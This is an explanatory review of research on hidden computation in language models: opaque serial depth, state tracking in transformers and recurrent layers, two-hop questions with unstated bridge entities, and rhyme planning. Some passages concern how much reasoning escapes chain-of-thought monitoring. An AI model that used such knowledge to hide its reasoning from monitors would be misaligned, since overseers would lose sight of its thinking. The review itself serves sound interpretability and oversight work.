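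Operations that can run at the same time count together as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' smallest example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a gigantic lookup table could compute the same function. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds.

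The answer depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Tokens count if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, if developers haven't added new symbols without such a meaning, and if they haven't retrained the model to use the old symbols as a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, this gives approximately

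depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 sequence length⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The width is the number of entries in the residual stream. It appears four times because a layer does four large matrix multiplications in a row. The first produces queries, keys and values, the next combines the heads' outputs, and the feedforward part does the other two. The sequence length comes from attention's sum over positions. Of the remaining 17 steps, 7 are for multiplying a query with a key of 128 numbers, 2 are for the extra width inside the feedforward part, and 8 are for small operations.

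For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to this figure, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. Developers have mostly made models bigger in other ways, so depth has grown slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. Sheffield and colleagues project that it will double every three to four years if current trends hold. They report that no open-source model that reasons in a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. They don't know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that.

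For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the formula gives a depth of 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues counted step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model because they allow a narrower set of basic operations, so a depth figure means little without its counting rules. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's.

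Sheffield and colleagues also admit that their measure can be misleading. It rates DeepSeek-V4-Pro as far deeper than similar models because each of the model's 61 layers runs two normalization routines of about 100 steps each, which adds 12,200 to the measured depth. Each routine works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any reasoning. They call this a flaw in their definition and suggest weighting paths by how much computation they involve.

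Another weakness is that the measure treats a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish. Its designers accepted this so that a company could calculate the number before training a model. The depth of 5,160 is also an upper limit set by the architecture, and a trained model may use much less.

### What one pass cannot track

Merrill, Li and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single forward pass with a code example. Five variables, a to e, start with the values 0 to 4, many lines then reassign them ("a, c = c, e"), and the model has to predict the final value of a. In state-tracking tasks like this one, a series of moves changes a situation, and the order of the moves matters. Following a shell game with five cups and many swaps is another example.

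Theorists have proved that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input, if each gate can take any number of inputs and compute their majority. The five-cup shell game is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, for which the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups for every possible number of swaps.

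Because the theorem covers every possible number of swaps, it doesn't prove that a 60-layer transformer must fail on any text short enough for it to take in. The model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes only 17 rounds for 131,072 swaps, and 60 layers might be enough for that. But training may not find this shortcut. When Merrill, Li and colleagues trained models on the task, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates rose, while a suitable recurrent network stayed close to perfect.

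For some problems, nobody knows a shortcut of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve this planning problem in general.

An LSTM or plain recurrent network can in principle solve the shell game easily, because it can hold the current arrangement in its state and apply one swap per token. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved that recurrent networks with a nonlinear update can also express much harder serial problems, given enough numerical precision. In their experiments, only these networks did well on a test of whether two points in a graph are connected. However, they are slower to train because their computation is harder to parallelize. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a computation that parallelizes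 as well as a transformer's takes a number of rounds proportional to 16 to 20. For nonlinear recurrent networks of ordinary precision, the number of rounds is probably proportional to 256 to 400.

A transformer can get around its limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it prints the arrangement of the cups after each swap, each forward pass handles only one swap. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, or 6.9 bits, so a single token can carry the state to the next pass. Theorists have shown that transformers with unlimited written steps can in principle carry out any computation. Blank tokens give the model more positions to compute in, but a transformer with any reasonable number of them stays within TC⁰. The extra power comes from the content of the tokens, and a state that doesn't fit in one token has to be spread over many or partly lost.

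### A fixed state beside the cache

The KV cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts, which has led developers to bring back recurrence in a new form. The new designs start from linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The head's output is then a sum of values, each multiplied by k_s · q_t, so the model can first add up the products v_s k_sᵀ into a single matrix S and then multiply S by each new query. It no longer needs the separate keys and values, so it replaces the cache with S, which stays the same size and changes with every token. Later designs differ mainly in how they remove old information from S to make room for new.

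| Design | Update of the state | What happens to old content |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ | it stays and piles up |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ | it all fades at the same rate |
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | the new value replaces what was stored under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | replacement, plus one fading rate |
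| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | S_t = S_(t-1) Diag(α_t) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | replacement, plus a separate fading rate for each entry of the key |

The gates α and β work much like the forget and input gates of an LSTM. They can also erase context quickly. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes converting a small transformer to KDA, where the forget gates start with a median half-life of about 6 tokens, or a gate value of roughly 0.9, though training can change that.

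A model can pass a state from token to token and still be unable to track a changing situation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) makes this point about Mamba, a family of state-space models. Mamba's update only scales the numbers in its state, and scaling by 0.5 and then 0.8 gives the same result as scaling by 0.8 and then 0.5. But when cups are swapped, the order of the swaps can change where the cups end up. Mamba has the same TC⁰ limit as the transformer. The paper also shows that a modest extension lets each token choose a matrix that mixes the numbers, and that the extended model learns to combine shuffles in a single layer.

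DeltaNet's update does mix them, and how well it can track depends on how large β may become. Merrill, Li and colleagues give an example with the key k = (1, −1)/√2. If β is 1, the update turns the pair (7, 3) into (5, 5), which erases the difference between the two numbers. If β is 2, it swaps them to give (3, 7). Several well-known models, including Kimi Linear, the predecessor of Kimi K3, keep β in the lower range. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) widened the ranges of both gates and proved that one KDA layer can then track every shuffle of four objects. The change made little difference to the ordinary performance of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so everyday text may not require much tracking of this kind.

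The fixed state has the opposite weakness to the transformer's. If a program begins with a million random bits and later needs the bit at position 36, a transformer can look it up in the cache, but a small matrix can't hold the whole list. Hybrid models therefore alternate the two kinds of layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve a task that needs both, in which the program shuffles the variables and then uses one of them to look up a bit. If the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, neither kind of layer can do this alone.

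Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. It matched the comparable transformer Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. On a test of recall from texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9 after both were extended to long texts in the same way. The layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced could look back only 4,096 tokens, so the gain on long texts may come partly from the new layers' longer reach.

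Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses the same pattern at a much larger scale. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention over a context of up to a million tokens. Each KDA head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. With 96 heads in each of the 69 layers, that makes about 109 million numbers, or 217 MB at 2 bytes each. The cache of the 60-layer transformer from earlier would reach that size after about 880 tokens. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the KDA layers, but its other 24 layers now read at most 2,048 selected positions for each new token, according to Raschka. Unselected positions stay in the cache and can be selected later.

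A recurrent layer adds a sideways route to the grid, since its state moves right without going up a layer. In an LSTM, this makes the opaque serial depth grow in proportion to the length of the text. At roughly ten operations per token, a text of 131,072 tokens gives a depth of more than a million. Unlike the LSTM's updates, those in the table are linear in the state, so two in a row amount to one update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge them in pairs, as with the swaps, and needs about 17 rounds for the whole text. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba and KDA as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even when the program runs them one token at a time. They still consider K3's additional depth somewhat concerning for monitoring its reasoning, though probably less so than the same depth from more layers.

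## Two-hop questions with an unspoken middle step

If one step depends on another, a model that answers without writing anything first has to fit both into its layers in the right order. Researchers have studied this mainly with factual questions such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder and his mother's name is Lula, but neither the question nor the one-word answer mentions Stevie Wonder.

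Formally, each relation is a function that takes one entity to another:

r1(e0) = e1: the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder

r2(e1) = e2: the mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula

A two-hop question gives an entity e0 and two relations, r1 and r2, and the answer is e2 = r2(r1(e0)). The unstated middle entity, e1 = r1(e0), is called the bridge entity, and each use of a relation is called a hop.

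A transformer could do the hops in order. Early layers would work out "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", attention would carry the result to the last token of the question, and later layers would look up his mother there. Most research on two-hop questions tests some version of this hypothesis.

### Right answers that bypass the bridge

A right answer doesn't show that the model used the bridge. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But the model may associate "Scarlett Johansson" with "United States" because it has often read them together, or it may guess the United States because that is a common answer when a question asks for a country.

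In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside the model instead of counting right answers. They used 45,595 questions of 52 kinds and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to read the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether this probability was higher than when the phrase was replaced with "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, it was higher in 71 percent of cases in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

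To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie Wonder". If the model uses this middle step, its predictions should then move closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did so in 64 percent of cases in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest, so this hop did not improve with size. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same question in up to 46 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if each test had an even chance of success. But the tests' actual success rates were 71 and 64 percent, which would give a joint rate of about 45 percent even if the two results were unrelated. The joint rate was much higher for some kinds of question, such as those asking for the anthem of a country identified by its president, where it was between 66 and 82 percent in all three models.

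*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) went back to counting answers but tried to remove the shortcuts. The researchers dropped every question whose e0 and e2 appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' mostly secret training data. They also excluded questions that a model might have answered without using e0. By their analysis, 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. The new dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions, and the researchers scored each of 41 models only on those for which it could answer both single hops.

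Without writing anything first, the best models correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 percent when it was a year. With a chain of thought the models did far better, and the kind of bridge mattered much less. However, only 166 of the questions have a country as the bridge, compared with 6,975 that have a year, and nearly all of the 166 ask for an anthem or a numeric country code. The result for countries shows that models can combine some facts that probably never appeared together in training, but it is weak evidence of how well they do on other topics.

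### A second hop that starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied whether the order of the layers explains why models that can answer both single questions so often fail on the combination. They used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into an unrelated prompt. The prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, where the copied state goes. The model then continues the text. If a state from "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" leads it to describe John Lennon, the state held enough information to identify him.

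The researchers compared questions that six models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite getting both single hops right. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found the bridge (at the end of e0) and the final answer (at the last token).

| Model | Layers | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers | Wrong answers repaired |
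|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected if the model makes the two hops in sequence. Biran and colleagues suggest that failures occur when the model finds the bridge so late that the remaining layers don't hold the fact needed for the second hop. An early layer might hold the fact about Yoko Ono, but a transformer can't pass information from a later layer back down to it.

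To test this, they used back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and lets the model run on from there. This corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which token they patched (the last column gives the range for each model).

These rates are generous because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some repairs may be luck. The researchers also point out that nobody can yet choose the right pair in advance. The timing evidence is mixed too, since the bridge appeared later in wrong answers in only four of the six models, and in one of those by just 0.2 layers. Running out of layers probably explains some failures, but other work suggests it can't explain all of them.

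### Facts that a model learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of linked statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each statement in 30 phrasings. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included worked two-hop questions to teach the models the task. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

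The models recalled the single facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the right answer was barely more probable than a random city from the other test questions.

Layer order can't account for such a complete failure. If the facts had been stored in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and performance stayed close to chance. The models did succeed when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming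 language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for the difference between real and invented facts in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. Suppose a network learns a → b and b → c. It writes b as an output for the first fact and reads b as an input for the second, and nothing in training forces it to treat the two as the same thing. Lin and colleagues added training examples of the form b → b, which they call an identity bridge. In the simplest version of their task, small transformers trained only on single facts and these examples answered nearly all the two-hop questions. Ordinary language models may learn something similar from copying and repeating text.

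However, the networks seem to have answered without going through the bridge entity. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model that gives each input token a row of scores for the possible outputs and adds up the rows. For the question (a, r1, r2), the rows for r1 and r2 only favour a type of output, such as final answers over bridge entities. The row for a must therefore score c above the other possible answers, which links a directly to c, although no training example contained both.

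The link forms because the row for b has to give high scores to both b and c, while the row for a has to give a high score to b. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find solutions in which rows share a pattern, so the row for a comes to give c a high score too. Lin and colleagues proved that, in the simplified model, this produces the right answer with the identity examples and fails without them. GPT-2-style networks behaved much like the simplified model, and their accuracy fell as the researchers raised the number of possible first relations from one to nine. With stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, accuracy improved and the network's state after (a, r1) came to resemble its state for b, which looks more like a real first hop.

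This result weakens the case for the earlier controls, which removed questions whose e0 and e2 appear together in the training data. A direct link between the two can still form from separate facts. Lin and colleagues looked for such links in large models by leaving out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". After fine-tuning on single facts, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability on these prompts, mostly for the questions they had learned to answer. But a model may retrieve the author from the novel's title even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "author", so the test doesn't clearly separate a direct link from a hop through the author.

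Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that success on a new two-hop question depends most on whether the second fact appeared in two-hop questions during training. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, but left 2,000 of the facts out of the two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions that used one of the 2,000 facts as the first hop, but it never got much above chance when one of them was the second hop.

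The network computed the bridge entity, the unspoken middle step, which showed up clearly by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at that layer with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. As training went on, the network answered correctly after this swap more often, and its accuracy on new questions rose along with it. So the network had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

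The network struggled because a two-hop question requires its upper layers to look up the second fact, and they had learned to do this only for facts that had served as second hops in training. When the network recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. The same explanation fits the Kevin and Python example, since ordinary text mentions Python's creator in many contexts.

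It might also explain the gap between countries and years, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Writers often describe a country indirectly and then give a fact about it, but they seldom mention who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone else was born. Pan and colleagues review work in which models didn't develop a general two-hop ability because ordinary text had too few combined facts relative to single ones.

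To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice (a looped transformer), so that the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when only the second hop was unpractised and to 84 percent when both hops were. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

The best evidence that a large model uses the bridge comes from experiments in which researchers replace it and predict the new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin".

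The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, a map of which internal parts influenced which others on one prompt. To make one, they train a more readable stand-in for the model's feedforward layers. The stand-in breaks the computation into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. Each active feature becomes a node, and an arrow between two nodes shows how strongly one feature directly raised or lowered the other. The researchers then remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

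In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which in turn activated features that make the model say "Austin". Features for the word "capital" separately activated features that favour the names of capitals. Dallas was also connected directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two hops.

Because the graph describes a stand-in, the researchers checked it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had recorded from a prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople", though some swaps took a stronger push than others. As with the patched adding network, a merely damaged model would be unlikely to give exactly these answers. (A later experiment with the Jacobian lens swapped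 a spider for an ant in much the same way.)

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among these successes.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a similar swap in Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, using puzzles that don't state the relations. A prompt might read "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the model has to infer from the examples that it should give the capital of the city's country, which makes China the bridge.

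The researchers prepared a second puzzle with a different kind of input and output, such as universities and telephone codes, that ended with a Swiss university. They copied the output of two neighbouring attention heads in layer 24 from this puzzle into the one about capitals. The model's answer shifted towards Bern, the Swiss capital, rather than 41, the Swiss telephone code, so the heads must have carried something close to "Switzerland" rather than the finished answer. In one set of these tests, the expected capital became the model's top choice more than 40 percent of the time and reached the top ten at least 73 percent of the time. Before the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

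The effect was strong with 20 examples in the prompt and weak with two. In the two-example prompts, the heads' outputs already differed somewhat by country, but the model made little use of these differences. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a weaker version of the same mechanism and solved far fewer of the puzzles.

### Heads that route the bridge in five languages

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same heads for this in different languages. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used only questions where the model could answer each hop separately but couldn't reach the final answer from a shortened version. Even then, Llama answered only 35 percent of the full questions correctly in English.

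The researchers scored each attention head by its contribution when the model had to find the bridge, minus its contribution when the question named the bridge. They then ablated the high-scoring heads one at a time and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely. Out of 5,120 heads in each model, 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen passed these tests in all five languages. Other groups of 8 to 87 heads were specific to particular languages and hardly overlapped with each other.

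Ablating the general heads in Llama cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of roughly five to eight, depending on the language. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it by about 5 percent at most. Some of this difference was to be expected, because the researchers chose the general heads partly because ablating them did harm.

In a more telling test, Kim and colleagues doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. This corrected between 37 and 52 percent of the errors in Llama and between 12 and 35 percent in Qwen, whereas doubling random heads corrected about 10 and 5 percent on average, respectively. In the corrected cases, the model had the facts it needed, even though its original answer didn't show them. It is still unclear why doubling works, because the heads' output was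 about equally strong in successes and failures. Stronger amplification also turns more correct answers into wrong ones.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Most of these experiments stop at two hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B. On the two-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. The bridge first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of e0, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer becoming readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at 5.6.

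Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers retrieve many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. On this view, the step-by-step sequence seen in two-hop questions is only the most likely of several routes.

The inversion is weaker evidence against the sequential picture than it appears from the layer numbers. The averages compare readings from two different tokens, and Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can be noisy in early layers, though the reversal in Llama remained after they filtered the results. GPT-J's averages for these two positions did not reverse on four-hop questions, but it had answered only 42 of those correctly. Patchscopes may also read an answer at layer 4 that the model doesn't use there. Disrupting the early states at the last few tokens affected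 GPT-J more than disrupting the end of e0 did. In Llama, the stronger model, it had a much smaller effect. The early answer in Llama may therefore be mostly an association that the model doesn't rely on.

The sequential account best describes how capable models answer two-hop questions about familiar facts that they have often used as a second step. The swaps in Claude and Gemma support the account for such questions, because replacing the bridge produced the predicted new answer. For chains of three or four hops, researchers have shown which entities they can read at which layer, but they haven't yet swapped each bridge in turn to test whether the answer changes to match. Even when a model does work through the hops, they may be only part of the computation, since Dallas also has a direct connection to "Austin".

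## Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In the Dallas example, the Texas features help produce the very next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study behind that example, also describes a hidden computation about a word several tokens away. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

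A model could improvise this line, starting with anything plausible and looking for a rhyming word only at the end. Or it could plan the line by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing words that lead there. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

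### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph. An important part of the path ran through the newline token at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. At the newline, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These then fed features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". The model only has to predict "His" at the newline, but later positions can still read the result from the KV cache.

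The researchers then changed the features at the newline and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They tried the same change at each of the other tokens in turn, and it had no effect.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is the best evidence against improvisation, because an improvising model would not need "rabbit" while choosing the third or fourth word of the line.

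In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the injection of "green" led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". (One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.)

That 70 percent measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their stand-in for the model may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes improvise. The suppression experiment is better evidence of what the model normally does, because it removed a word the model had already represented, but the detailed results come from a single couplet.

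The finished poem includes "rabbit" but doesn't show when the model arrived at that word. "Habit" was also a candidate, but it doesn't appear in the poem.

### Preparation and by-products

A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the model isn't preparing for them. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took single states from GPT-J and inserted them into an unrelated prompt, which they had trained to bring out information about later tokens. One state came from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". They tested whether the model could still predict "York" when given this state and the word "New". Across 1,000 test cases, it got the token after next right more than 48 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with 20.1 percent for a table of common word pairs. But a state that leads to "New" because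 of Madison Square Garden will naturally contain information about New York, which the model needs to predict the next word and which also happens to help with the one after.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such by-products breadcrumbs and contrast them with pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it may help with later tokens, though it is useless for the next one. Training can produce pre-caching even though each position is scored only on its own next token. The error signal from a bad prediction at position 50 passes back through attention and also adjusts how the model computes its states at position 10.

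Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by blocking these backward signals during training. The resulting "myopic" model can still read earlier states, but it wasn't trained to make those states useful later. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the network receives a series of random numbers and usually has to output the current one, but occasionally has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer network can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but not if it has to compute all ten at the end. When the sum came up 30 percent of the time, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even when the sum came up only 1 percent of the time.

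So transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens. With ordinary text, though, blocking the signals made little difference to a small model with the design of GPT-2:

| Training | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94 percent as much. Most of what earlier states contribute is therefore breadcrumbs, at least in a small model trained on passages of 64 tokens. In further experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training increased the loss more in larger models.

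*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from a hidden state, then checked which features the map relied on. Features that the model had learned to help with predictions at later positions contributed less than features that directly helped predict the next token. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

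These are averages over ordinary text, which may seldom call for a plan. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on two kinds of artificial data. The states of models trained on strings generated by a grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, but those of models trained to find a path carried a good deal about later ones. Rhyme seems to be another exception. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead in general text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. It did far better from the newline in couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens later.

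### Which models plan a rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning beyond being able to read a coming word from a state. The state must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". But it doesn't need "Austin" to write "is", so this meets only the first condition.

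Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model must represent "accountant" in some form before it can choose between "a" and "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common article and apparently the default.

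Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. They then removed the last word from the original and steered second lines and had the model supply one, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme equally often with either line, so the model had not written the steered line to suit its ending. Their feature circuits suggest something close to improvisation. Towards the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" direct attention back to the first line's ending, and the model gets the rhyme from there. In a few couplets, features for a specific word were active slightly before the model wrote it, such as "night" just before "in the night".

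Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning is universal. In every model, steering the state at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme of the second. This is weak evidence of planning by itself, because making "wing" look like a word ending in "-ight" changes the rhyme sound the model retrieves, whether it does so at the start of the second line or only at the end.

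Their other test is more convincing. They took the second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. It chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, although the prompt no longer contained a line to rhyme with. The middle of the line must therefore have made those endings more likely. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed a weak effect of this kind because their steering produced the rhyme regardless of the line.

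Neither result requires a plan at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues found one in Claude. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme well from that position only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In models of up to 70 billion parameters, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the newline with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the line then ended with the other couplet's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The margin of error is wide (48 to 78 percent) because they used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the patch did almost nothing, even though a probe could read the rhyme at the newline. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

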